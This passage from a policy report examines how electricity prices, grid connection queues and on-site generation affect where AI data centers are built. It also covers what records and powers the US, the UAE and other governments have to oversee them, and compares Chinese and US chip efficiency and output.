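*Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, lists 41 possible ways to connect large users faster. They include studying requests in groups, ordering equipment before anyone needs it and letting developers build their own substations. A few would change how large users pay for electricity, but none relies on making it cheaper to produce.

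### The separate queue for power plants

In news stories, "interconnection queue" usually means the list of power plants waiting to connect to the grid. Data centers go through a different process. Berkeley Lab's annual *Queued Up* has the best data on the queue, but it covers plants and batteries, not large users.

The latest edition, which the American Public Power Association summarized in July 2026, counts 2,061 gigawatts of projects. That is 10% less than a year earlier and well below the peak of nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023. The queue shrank partly because developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts in 2025.

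Most projects in the queue never get built. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and 75% had been withdrawn. Even after signing a connection agreement, more than 40% drop out. The median project that signed an agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years for it, and reaching commercial operation takes more than five years from the first request. The wait shows signs of shortening. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, the data company that works with Berkeley Lab on the report, gives a median of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026.

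Power plants can face other obstacles after signing a grid connection agreement. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) reports that plants with signed agreements in its region total 51 gigawatts, but that state permits and supply chain problems have slowed many of them and others aren't being built at all.

The two processes affect each other, because a utility may refuse a new data center until there are enough plants to supply it. But no one has equally good data on large users. PJM doesn't keep a queue for them. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) explains that PJM relies on utilities to report the demand they expect each year. Utilities must now state which customers have signed contracts and ask customers whether they have filed the same request elsewhere.

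Duplicate and speculative requests are a serious problem. Oncor, a Texas utility, had more than 180 gigawatts of large users in its queue in May, according to Kahrl and Frick's July 2026 presentation. That is six times Epoch AI's estimate for all the world's AI chips and supporting equipment at the end of 2025, so most of those projects can't be real AI data centers that will open soon. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data center requests "vanish" when utilities ask developers to pay.

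### What does a year's delay cost?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model of a 100-megawatt site also estimates the cost of opening late. It covers construction, chips, running costs, taxes and revenue for the same hypothetical site in ten countries. For each country, it uses a rough median of the time from a project's approval to its first running chips, based on completed and announced projects. The US figure is 24 months, which excludes the time spent finding land and getting permission to build on it, so the full wait is longer.

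The table shows how much of a US site's lifetime value, roughly $10 billion, each change would remove.

| Change | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises 50% | $221 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Gas turbines for on-site power cost twice as much | $168 million |

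At full capacity, the site would earn nearly $200 million a month, but a year's delay would cost only $550 million because it would mostly postpone that revenue. The delay still has a cost because money that arrives later is worth less to an investor.

If a fall in the electricity price helps as much as an equal rise hurts, free electricity would add $441 million, less than opening a year sooner would. A 90% fall would add about $400 million, as much as opening eight or nine months sooner. A developer would therefore turn down a site with almost free power if the connection took a year longer than at an ordinary site.

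The result depends on AI computing staying very profitable, since a delay costs less when profits are thin. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private. The model could understate the cost of delay because it assumes that chips arrive near the end of construction. The reference run's 32,500 H100s cost about $1.3 billion with their servers and network. If a developer already had them and stored them in a warehouse for a year, they would lose about $360 million in value, while the electricity to run them for that year would cost about $26 million.

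Developers lack sites with working lines, substations and enough generation to supply them. Without these, cheap energy is of little use because a company can't get it to its chips.

### Why cheap power could make the queue longer

Cheaper generation can slow grid connections down, as the history of solar power shows. Lazard's estimate of the cost of solar fell 90% between 2009 and 2021. Over roughly the same period, the average time to connect a new US power plant rose from less than two years to five. Phillips-Robins and colleagues partly blame the large number of small renewable projects, which overwhelmed a process meant for a few big plants. A slowdown in building transmission lines also contributed. The country built an average of 700 miles a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year from 2012 to 2016.

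Cheap power would also lead cryptocurrency miners and other large users to join the same queue for grid connections as AI developers. Speculators would join too, since a place in the queue would be worth more.

Fees do little to stop duplicate requests. According to the Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a 2025 Texas law makes large users pay at least $100,000 for a connection study. If a year's delay costs a serious developer $550 million, the fees for filing the same request in twenty places are small by comparison. The law probably helps more by requiring developers to show that they control the site and to disclose any requests to other Texas utilities.

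Where a utility turns customers away because it lacks generation, building many new plants could both lower the price of power and shorten the wait for a connection. The plants would first have to get through their own queue.

Cheap batteries might help sooner. Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand peaks. The IEA estimates that the United States and the EU could fit in about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if these could draw less from the grid 1% of the time. A site with enough batteries could do that without stopping its chips. But this depends on the price of batteries, and hardly at all on the price of electricity.

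Weaker demand could also lower prices and shorten queues at the same time. PJM had planned to buy 6,800 megawatts of extra capacity to cover its shortfall, but the purchase could shrink to 630 megawatts after utilities cut their forecasts for large users, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If prices then fell, someone who looked only at prices could easily and wrongly conclude that cheap power had shortened the queue.

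### What regulators did in 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates high-voltage transmission between states and the wholesale electricity market. States decide where power plants go and regulate sales to final customers. Most of Texas has its own grid, so FERC has little power there, although Texas has some of the longest lists of proposed data centers.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM, to either justify their rules for large users or propose new ones within 60 days. It wanted faster studies, a fairer split of upgrade costs, and clearer terms for data centers that sit next to a power plant or agree to use less power when supply is short. The operators also had 30 days to report how they would secure enough generation.

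In the orders, FERC suggested that a "large load" should mean one with a peak of at least 50 megawatts, and that studies should take 60 to 90 days, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). One of the six grid operators, the Southwest Power Pool in the central states, already had a faster route for large users that bring new generation on site or nearby. EPRI reports that study and approval on this route take 90 days. FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act: "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

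PJM had meanwhile proposed its own plan, which would have let it cut power to large users that hadn't brought matching new generation. On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan, including an interim service for large users and the rules on bringing new capacity. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC thought the power cuts would intrude on the states' authority and might be discriminatory.

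PJM tried again on November 16 with a proposal to study new plants and large users together, in a process it expects to take one year instead of two (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). Earlier in the process than now, developers would have to put up money and show that they are ready to build. PJM has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027.

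Other operators filed at the same time, bringing the total to five (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). Their filings focused on flexible demand, rules for bringing new capacity, and cost transparency, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

*The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026) argues that PJM's plan would slow down both new plants and new customers. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members want quick connections, so the objection isn't a defense of the old system. A joint study has an obvious weakness because many plants later withdraw. If a data center's result depends on one of them, engineers may have to repeat the work.

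Even if the plan succeeds, it would only speed up the studies, which PJM acknowledges are the part its planners can influence. A developer who gets an answer in one year may still wait two more years for a transformer.

### Generating power on site

Some developers avoid the wait by building their own power plants. This can cut the time to first operation by a year or more, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, although getting the equipment still takes one to two years. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the best-known example, uses about 460 megawatts of gas turbines, enough to power eight or nine reference runs at once if none of the turbines are kept as spares. OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas also used turbines for part of its first phase, and Meta plans 400 megawatts of on-site power in Ohio.

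Little of the on-site power planned for US data centers is running yet. Lawson and colleagues cite an analysis of announced projects by the research firm Cleanview, which found that about 25% of planned US data center capacity would use on-site power. But only 2 gigawatts was running by mid-2026, or 2.2% of the on-site power that developers had announced. Most developers still prefer to buy from the utility when they can.

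Buyers also have to wait for gas turbines. Large ones take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028. Data centers compete with ordinary power plants for turbines, and Interconnection.fyi counts 305 gigawatts of gas projects waiting for grid connections in mid-2026, up 23% in six months. Smaller turbines and engines arrive sooner but are also getting scarce.

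On-site gas also costs more than grid power in most places. A site without grid backup needs spare turbines and often batteries. The gas plant pollutes the local air, and contractors have little experience of running gigawatt-scale sites this way. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that most operators see on-site power as a bridge until the grid connection arrives, and some in the industry call it a "temporary solution at best". The extra cost rarely deters developers, because doubling the price of the turbines would cost less than a third as much as a year's delay.

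In March 2026, large technology companies pledged to pay for their own power. The pledge covers who pays, so it won't speed up grid connections by itself. It may push more companies toward on-site generation, which they can afford while AI computing remains so profitable.

Cheap on-site power would shorten the wait only if developers could install it sooner than they could get a grid connection. Solar panels are easy to buy, but a developer who builds solar for AI data centers told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permits were the main bottleneck, because the panels take up so much land. Small reactors need a federal license, and enhanced geothermal plants need drilling rigs and suitable rock.

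### Approvals that remain without the grid

A developer that bypasses the grid still needs other approvals. The details vary by state, but the table gives the usual pattern.

| Approval | Who usually grants it | What the file can show | Needed for a site off the grid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator | Location, peak megawatts, timetable | No |
| Air permit | State or local air agency | Number, type and size of turbines or generators | Yes, if the site burns fuel |
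| Gas supply | Pipeline company, with federal or state approval for new lines | Route and capacity of the pipeline | Only for gas |
| Land use and building permits | City or county | Owner, floor area, site layout | Usually |
| Water | Local water utility or state agency | Volume of water for cooling, discharges | Yes, if cooling uses much water |

Permits can be quick to get. OpenAI's Stargate site got its first permit for on-site turbines within two weeks of applying. At Amazon's New Carlisle site, officials handled air permits during construction, and nearly 500 megawatts was online within eighteen months.

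### Does grid approval work as AI oversight?

Grid approval slows construction and creates records. An overseer might value both effects, but the records are much more useful.

A delay gives governments more time to prepare, but it affects a hospital or a steel plant as much as an AI developer. It may even favor the biggest AI companies, since they can best afford turbines or a more expensive site that already has a connection. A delay also has no effect on chips that are already running.

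If a typical US project takes 24 months from approval to its first running chips, an overseer who reads the grid connection files could know about a site two years before it trains anything. On-site power shortens that lead time. The first phase of Stargate took 13 months, and xAI opened its Memphis site in 122 days.

A connection file shows where the site is, how much power the applicant wants and when. In Texas, the applicant must also disclose any backup generators that can cover more than half of the site's demand. FERC's June orders could add a continuing source of data, because FERC was concerned, for reliability reasons, that current rules don't make large users provide hourly forecasts and live readings, or let operators disconnect them remotely. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026), a report from ESIG, a nonprofit group of grid engineers, warns that the power draw of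 AI sites can swing with the intensity of training and inference, which can disturb the grid.

Applicants don't have to state in any of these files which chips the site uses, who rents them or what is being trained on them. Utility engineers have no reason to ask and usually lack the legal authority to do so. The applicant may be a property company set up for the project, and utilities often treat the details as confidential. Kahrl and Frick list more transparent queue data among their remedies, but their aim is to help developers plan.

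The 50-megawatt threshold in FERC's suggested definition would also be too high for AI oversight. The reference run needs only slightly more power than that, and a developer could avoid the new rules by spreading the run over 180 days instead of 90, which would take less than 30 megawatts. FERC's definition also excludes sites that share a connection with a power plant, although its orders deal with those separately.

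The simplest improvement would be for utilities to send an AI regulator a copy of each large connection agreement when the customer signs it. By then, many speculative projects have dropped out, but construction has often barely started. The regulator could then ask the operator about chips and users, as it would under the 5-megawatt reporting threshold suggested above. Sites of that size often connect to the local distribution network, so the requirement to send agreements would have to apply to local utilities as well as regional grid operators.

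How well this worked would depend on the form that cheap power took.

| Case | Wait for power | Records available to an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap grid power | About the same, or longer as more users apply | Connection files continue, but more of them have nothing to do with AI |
| Cheap on-site power | Shorter, if the equipment is quick to get and install | No connection file if the site stays off the grid, but land and building permits remain |
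| Cheap power in only a few countries | Depends on the country, from about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany | Files are in the hands of the host government, which may not share them |

Cheaper electricity would be easiest for an overseer to handle if it came from the grid, because every new site would still have to apply to a utility. Even if the price fell by 90%, the application would contain the same information.

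How visible a site with cheap on-site power would be depends largely on the technology. A gas-powered site needs an air permit that lists its turbines, which can reveal nearly as much about its size as a grid connection file. A site that runs on solar panels and batteries may not need an air permit, but it would be hard to hide, because the 233 megawatts of panels that could supply the reference run in PJM's region would cover more than a thousand acres. An enhanced geothermal plant takes up far less land and burns nothing, so it could leave the fewest records, mostly drilling and building permits held by a county that has never dealt with an AI company.

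## Would data centers move to where power is cheap, and who would oversee them there?

Cheap electricity alone probably wouldn't move much AI computing across borders, because companies gain more from opening a site sooner than from a lower power bill. If an American developer did move abroad, it would still be subject to American company law and conditions on chip exports. But only the host country's government could send inspectors into the building or cut off its electricity.

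### Where AI computing is now

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing, China 14% and the European Union less than 5%. Europe's major publicly reported AI sites together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major site publicly known to be running.

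Their model also ranks ten countries, excluding China, by the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt site. The UAE comes first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, and Germany comes last. The order closely follows time to power, and changing those times reorders the list. Time to power is about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

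| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Baseline | UAE first, then the United States, Finland, Canada and India |
| US projects open nine months sooner | United States rises to first |
| US projects open a year later | United States falls to fifth |
| Indian projects open a year sooner | India rises to second |
| Short Gulf war: UAE projects open six months late, at higher cost | UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States |
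| Long Gulf war: UAE projects open a year late, at still higher cost | UAE falls to sixth, 7.8% behind the United States |

The gaps between the top countries are small compared with the model's uncertainty. The model assumes that a site earns the same revenue in every country, and a revenue difference of just over 2% would cancel the UAE's lead. The timelines are also based on a favorable location within each country, such as Texas rather than Massachusetts.

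### Why cheap power has moved little so far

GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compares a 100-megawatt site in the UAE with one in the United States. It finds that total costs are similar and that energy is cheaper in the United States. The estimate is provisional because nobody had yet built a data center that large in the UAE, and it leaves out differences in connection time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues include those differences, which are the main reason the UAE comes out ahead in their model. GovAI suggests that American companies may be interested in the UAE because of subsidies, the business an investment could bring, or as a hedge against delays at home.

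Finland and Canada have cheap power and cool climates, yet both rank below the United States. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data center's upfront cost and is priced much the same everywhere, so local advantages affect only a small part of the total. In the Carnegie Endowment model, an 18-month delay costs a US site $877 million, while free electricity would gain it only about $441 million. Projects in Germany take 18 months longer, and free electricity there would make up only about half of the resulting loss.

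Cheap power would attract more computing to a country if several other conditions were also met. Chips would have to become abundant, so that electricity made up a larger share of costs. The country would have to connect new sites about as quickly as the United States does, and the US government would have to allow chip exports there. The country would also need enough generating capacity to keep power cheap after the data centers arrived. The Gulf states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of US output. At full capacity, the UAE's planned AI campus alone could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

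If these conditions held, training would probably move first. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects companies to put data centers that serve users near their customers, but to train models wherever they can get enough power. That would be a problem for overseers, because most compute thresholds measure training.

### Host, home and supplier

The host country has the most direct powers over a data center. It can inspect it, refuse it a license or order the utility to cut its power. It can also tax the operator and require it to work with a local partner. But it needs laws that allow this and officials who can work out what the chips are doing. Hosting a foreign company's data center doesn't automatically give a government control over the models trained there.

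The developer's home country can regulate the company wherever its chips are. California's SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model by its training compute, not by the location of the data center. The home government can demand documents and fine the company, but it needs the host country's consent to inspect a data center there. A government can also regulate models sold in its own market, as the EU does, even if the developer and its data centers are elsewhere.

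The country that controls the chips can set conditions before it lets them leave. Its leverage is greatest then, though buyers will want replacements every three to six years. The United States restricts chip exports by buyer as well as by destination. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, need a license wherever they operate (Wise, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in the Gulf.

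### Who can demand what in the UAE?

The US and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it. The governments promised checks on customers and said the computing was "reserved for US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) "and approved cloud service providers." Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in exchange for advanced chips. The first phase is a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with 200 megawatts due to open in 2026.

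At first, the United States allowed G42 far fewer chips than the campus could power. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, from November 2025, approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the company. At about 1.8 kilowatts each, they would draw 63 megawatts, or just over 1% of the planned capacity. The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) lists publicizing those requirements as a policy consideration.

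The US loosened its limits on AI chip exports to the UAE on July 10, 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies and a list of approved companies can import AI chips without a license. The list includes G42, its affiliate Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* adds Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Other buyers still need a license, as do approved buyers if any end user isn't approved.

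The two Emirati companies must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their status. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define this phrase. If it means G42 must come under American company law, the United States would gain the powers of a home country over G42, in addition to those it has as a supplier.

The table shows how the powers divide under the current arrangement.

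| Demand | UAE | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the building | Yes | With the UAE's consent, which could be a condition of chip approval |
| Cut off the electricity | Yes, through state-owned utilities | No |
| Find out what OpenAI trains there | Yes, if it makes this a condition of operating | Partly, through state laws on frontier developers |
| Find out what G42 trains there | Yes | Only through chip conditions, unless G42 becomes a US company |
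| Stop further chip deliveries | Yes, by blocking imports | Yes, by withdrawing approval |

The UAE has the strongest formal powers but may have little reason to use them against its own company, G42. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. An Emirati AI regulator would inspect a project that the ruling family regards as central to the country's future.

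American oversight has a different weakness. The United States has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop smugglers from diverting sensitive goods, but confirming that chips are in the right building doesn't show what they are being used to train. License-free access also removes the chance to review individual shipments and add conditions. The main remaining threat is to take a company off the approved list, which is a drastic step against an ally and hard to use over a late safety report.

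The war with Iran has complicated inspections further. Reuters' sources expect the UAE to spread most of the campus over several locations after Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the country. Officials are considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. These changes are meant to protect against missiles and drones, but they would give inspectors more sites to visit.

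### Can governments trade fast power for safety?

Developers want power quickly and governments can supply it, so governments can set conditions in return. Developers have a strong reason to agree, since opening a year sooner is worth about $550 million to a 100-megawatt site. A developer should accept any conditions that cost less than the saved time is worth, unless it has a better offer elsewhere.

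In early 2025, the Institute for Progress proposed in its *Compute in America* series that the federal government create "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up their permits and help finance their power plants. In return, companies would have to protect their models from theft by foreign governments. The think tank argues that companies now spend too little on security because each fears falling behind its competitors. A requirement that applied to all of them would reduce that fear. The government could also require safety tests or reports on large training runs in exchange for the same help, but the proposal is mainly about security.

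President Biden had tried a version of this in January 2025, with an executive order that offered federal land for AI data centers and set some security requirements. The Institute for Progress criticized the order for requiring clean energy, doing too little to speed up permits and setting security requirements that were too weak. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025. That month, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

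Other governments offer faster approvals in exchange for energy or economic benefits. Australia has promised regulatory priority to AI data centers that serve its "national interests", for example by funding renewable energy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest similar criteria for fast-tracking projects, such as paying for grid upgrades or using less power when supply is short. None of their criteria concerns which models a site trains. But a utility can ask what its customers compute. Hydro-Québec has a separate rate for blockchain computing of 50 kilowatts or more, and customers who misstate their use when they apply can face different connection costs.

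Texas's SB 6, a 2025 law, comes closest to giving officials an off switch. It requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when the grid runs short of power. As written, the law would be a weak tool for AI oversight. The reference run needs only 51 to 59 megawatts, which is below the threshold, a dangerous model wouldn't count as a grid emergency, and a site with enough backup generators could keep its chips running. Lawmakers could add an AI emergency as a trigger and extend shutoff orders to on-site generators, but they would have to decide who could declare an emergency and on what evidence.

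The trade would run into different problems in the three cases of cheap electricity.

Developers would still want grid connections if grid power were cheap, but governments might not be able to supply them quickly. Officials can move one project up the queue, but that doesn't increase the supply of transformers. If every data center got priority, connections would soon take as long as they do in the ordinary queue. The trade could therefore work for a limited number of large sites, provided federal officials, states and utilities agreed on which ones.

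With cheap on-site power, developers would no longer need the government to supply electricity, but they might still value the land and permits it could offer. According to the Institute for Progress, promising geothermal resources in the western United States overlap substantially with land that the federal government can lease. A developer that wanted to drill there would have to negotiate with the government. A developer with a small reactor on private land would need a nuclear license, but regulators couldn't easily extend their review of the reactor to an AI model.

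If only a few countries had cheap power, developers would want it and those countries could supply it, but a host that asked for safety commitments could still lose the project to another that didn't. The UAE deal suggests a way around this. The US government couldn't offer power quickly there, so it asked for commitments in return for chips. It could ask for safety tests in the same way, as long as no other supplier offered comparable chips without conditions.

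### Do construction limits push data centers abroad?

An earlier report in the Institute for Progress series argued that data centers do move for power. It forecast that AI data centers worldwide could need more than 130 gigawatts of additional power by 2030, while US generation would grow by only 30 gigawatts, so most new capacity would have to go abroad. The report cited a pitch for a 5-gigawatt campus in Brazil and Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42. It is too early to judge a forecast for 2030, but the United States still had most of the world's AI computing in 2025, partly because of on-site gas power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without on-site gas, American data center timelines would look more like Germany's.

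They also argue that a national moratorium like the one in Senator Sanders's bill would cede the field to authoritarian competitors. This is plausible, but they don't measure how many projects a ban would push abroad. Their figures suggest that the shift would be slow. If other countries now account for a quarter of construction, in line with their share of computing, they would have to build four times as fast to replace what the United States stopped building. New sites would also take years to open.

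A national U.S. ban on building AI data centers would probably slow construction worldwide for the first few years, then push more of it abroad the longer it lasted. How much moved would depend on whether chips or powered sites were scarcer outside the United States. If foreign sites had spare power, they could quickly take the chips that American sites no longer needed. The U.S. government could prevent some of this by limiting chip exports, but American chip companies would object strongly. Cheap power abroad would make moving only a little more attractive.

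Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centers. If one state passed a ban, most projects would probably go to another, since developers already choose sites in friendly states. Federal agencies would have the same powers over them there.

### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to put data centers in space, where they would need no land or grid connection and their solar panels could work almost around the clock. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 in November 2025. At 40% utilization, one H100 would take about 8,000 years to complete the reference run. Google also announced plans in November 2025 to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Its researchers estimated that launching a data center would cost about as much as powering one on Earth only if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, which might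 happen by the mid-2030s. In January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites, but its application is weak evidence that it will build them.

Even in constant sunlight, satellites would need about 100,000 square meters of solar panels with 30% efficiency to supply the reference run's 42 megawatts. They would also need large radiators, because space has no air or water to carry the heat away.

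Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. The United States could therefore be the host country, the home country and the supplier for an American company's orbital data center. It couldn't send an inspector or ask a utility to cut the power, but it could attach conditions to the launch license.

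## Could cheap electricity make up for less efficient chips?

Cheap electricity can offset most of the extra running cost of less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. China is the best real-world test because it has plenty of power but too few AI chips, largely due to US export controls.

### Comparing two chips

The cost of a given amount of computing has two main parts:

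Cost = chip cost + (power drawn × hours × price of electricity)

A less efficient chip uses more electricity for the same work, so it saves money only if it costs less to buy. The cheaper electricity is, the smaller that discount has to be.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 much faster chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, Huawei's system draws 559 kilowatts and reaches 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, while Nvidia's draws 145 kilowatts and reaches 1.8 × 10^17. Huawei's system therefore uses 2.3 times as much energy per FLOP. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) put the ratio at 2.5 in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*.

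At the same utilization, the reference run's computing would take about 56,000 megawatt-hours on Nvidia's system and 129,000 on Huawei's. The table uses these amounts for two hypothetical chips and assumes that the hardware for the run costs $100 million with the efficient chip and $95 million with the less efficient one.

| Price of electricity per megawatt-hour | Total with the efficient chip | Total with the less efficient chip |
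|---|---|---|
| $90 | $105.0 million | $106.6 million |
| $50 | $102.8 million | $101.5 million |
| $10 | $100.6 million | $96.3 million |

The less efficient chip becomes the better buy once electricity costs less than about $68, but only because the two hardware prices are so close. At $90, the less efficient chip adds $6.6 million to the electricity bill, so even free power can't reduce its cost disadvantage by more than that.

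Huawei's chips aren't cheaper than Nvidia's for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei planned to release in late 2026, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times the peak 4-bit computing per dollar. Hardware for a run that would cost $100 million with Nvidia's chips would cost about $340 million with Huawei's, and cheap electricity would hardly change the comparison.

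Cheap power could matter more for running finished models, where speed often depends on how quickly a chip can read its memory. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so electricity costs could determine which is cheaper. Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable and now compete mainly on the price of the service, which depends on electricity.

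That argument works only if electricity is a large share of the cost. *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Baidu's chief financial officer, Henry He, told investors electricity can be about 35% of the cost of inference. This is several times the share in the American estimates above, and Henry He didn't give the calculation behind it. If the figure is right, halving the price of electricity would make inference about 17% cheaper.

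### China's electricity subsidies

Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips in September 2025, which left companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent with higher electricity bills, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025). The companies complained to regulators. On November 4, the Financial Times reported that local governments had increased subsidies that cut the energy bills of some of the largest data centers by up to half (quoted in Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025)).

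Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered the discount only to data centers that used Chinese chips. The discount lowered the price to about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or $56 per megawatt-hour. The provinces also offered cash incentives, reportedly enough to run a data center for about a year.

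The subsidy seems to have more than covered the extra electricity that Chinese chips used compared with Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market. Switching to Chinese chips reportedly raised power use by 30% to 50%, and an operator that used 50% more power at half the price would pay only 75% of its old bill. But even at half price, a CloudMatrix would cost about 15% more to power than a GB200 system, which Chinese companies couldn't legally buy.

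Some of China's power is cheap without a subsidy. Electricity can reportedly cost as little as 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in the western provinces of Ningxia and Gansu, compared with 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai. The typical gap is probably smaller, since Tom's Hardware puts prices in the inland provinces about 30% below those on the coast. An operator in Qinghai, also in the west, said that locating there cut its yearly electricity costs by about 30% (Zhang, 2026, *AI缺电有了新解法！这家产业园刚获批竟吸引百亿元投资*).

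The Qinghai site is in Hainan prefecture, which generated 47.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and used only 1.7 billion itself. The 17 data center projects registered there would together use about 1 billion a year.

In 2026, governments and companies looked for other ways to get data centers cheap power:

- In Ningxia, a project that supplies data centers directly from 500 megawatts of solar panels started in May, and Xie's article mentions plans for another 1,500 megawatts of wind.
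- In Horinger, Inner Mongolia, wind and solar farms supply a group of data centers over a 41-kilometer private line, with the grid as backup. The operator told Wang (2026), in *算力用电剧增 中国求解“算电”难题*, that this had lowered the centers' power costs by about 20%.
- Two Inner Mongolian cities signed $20.3 billion of computing and equipment projects in August, according to Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the state-run Global Times.
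- Shanghai said in October that it would give computing centers a cheaper off-peak rate. The notice in Yicai's *上海：优化算力中心用电价格政策，扩大农业分时电价政策实施范围* (2026) doesn't mention whose chips they use.

### How many chips can China make?

A developer would need about 12,900 of the Nvidia chips in GB200 systems or 41,200 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to match the reference run, whatever the price of electricity. Patel and colleagues describe China as short of chips but not power, and later estimates support this.

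Most of these estimates put Chinese output at a few percent of American output. McGuire wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025 that Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia even if it made far more chips than most analysts expected. The Hudson Institute cites an even lower forecast by the Institute for Progress. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives a much higher figure for China, but it counts the chips installed in each country, including imports, and ignores differences in speed.

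| Source | What it compares | China's or Huawei's output or stock, relative to the other side's |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Chinese and US chip production | 1–4% in 2025, 1–2% in 2026 |
| McGuire, high case | Computing power made by Huawei and Nvidia | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Institute for Progress, cited by Hudson Institute | Computing power made by Huawei and the US | 1–2% in 2026 |
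| Epoch AI | Computing power made by Huawei and Nvidia | Under 4% in 2026, or 6% at most |
| CSIS | Number of chips installed in China and the US | 32% at the end of 2025 |

Estimates of Huawei's production have risen. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. In his high case, McGuire assumed that Huawei alone would make 800,000, which he considered very aggressive. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. Huawei's share of computing power is still small because Nvidia made 4.5 million much faster chips.

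For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Converted to H100-equivalents, that is 880,000 against 23 million.

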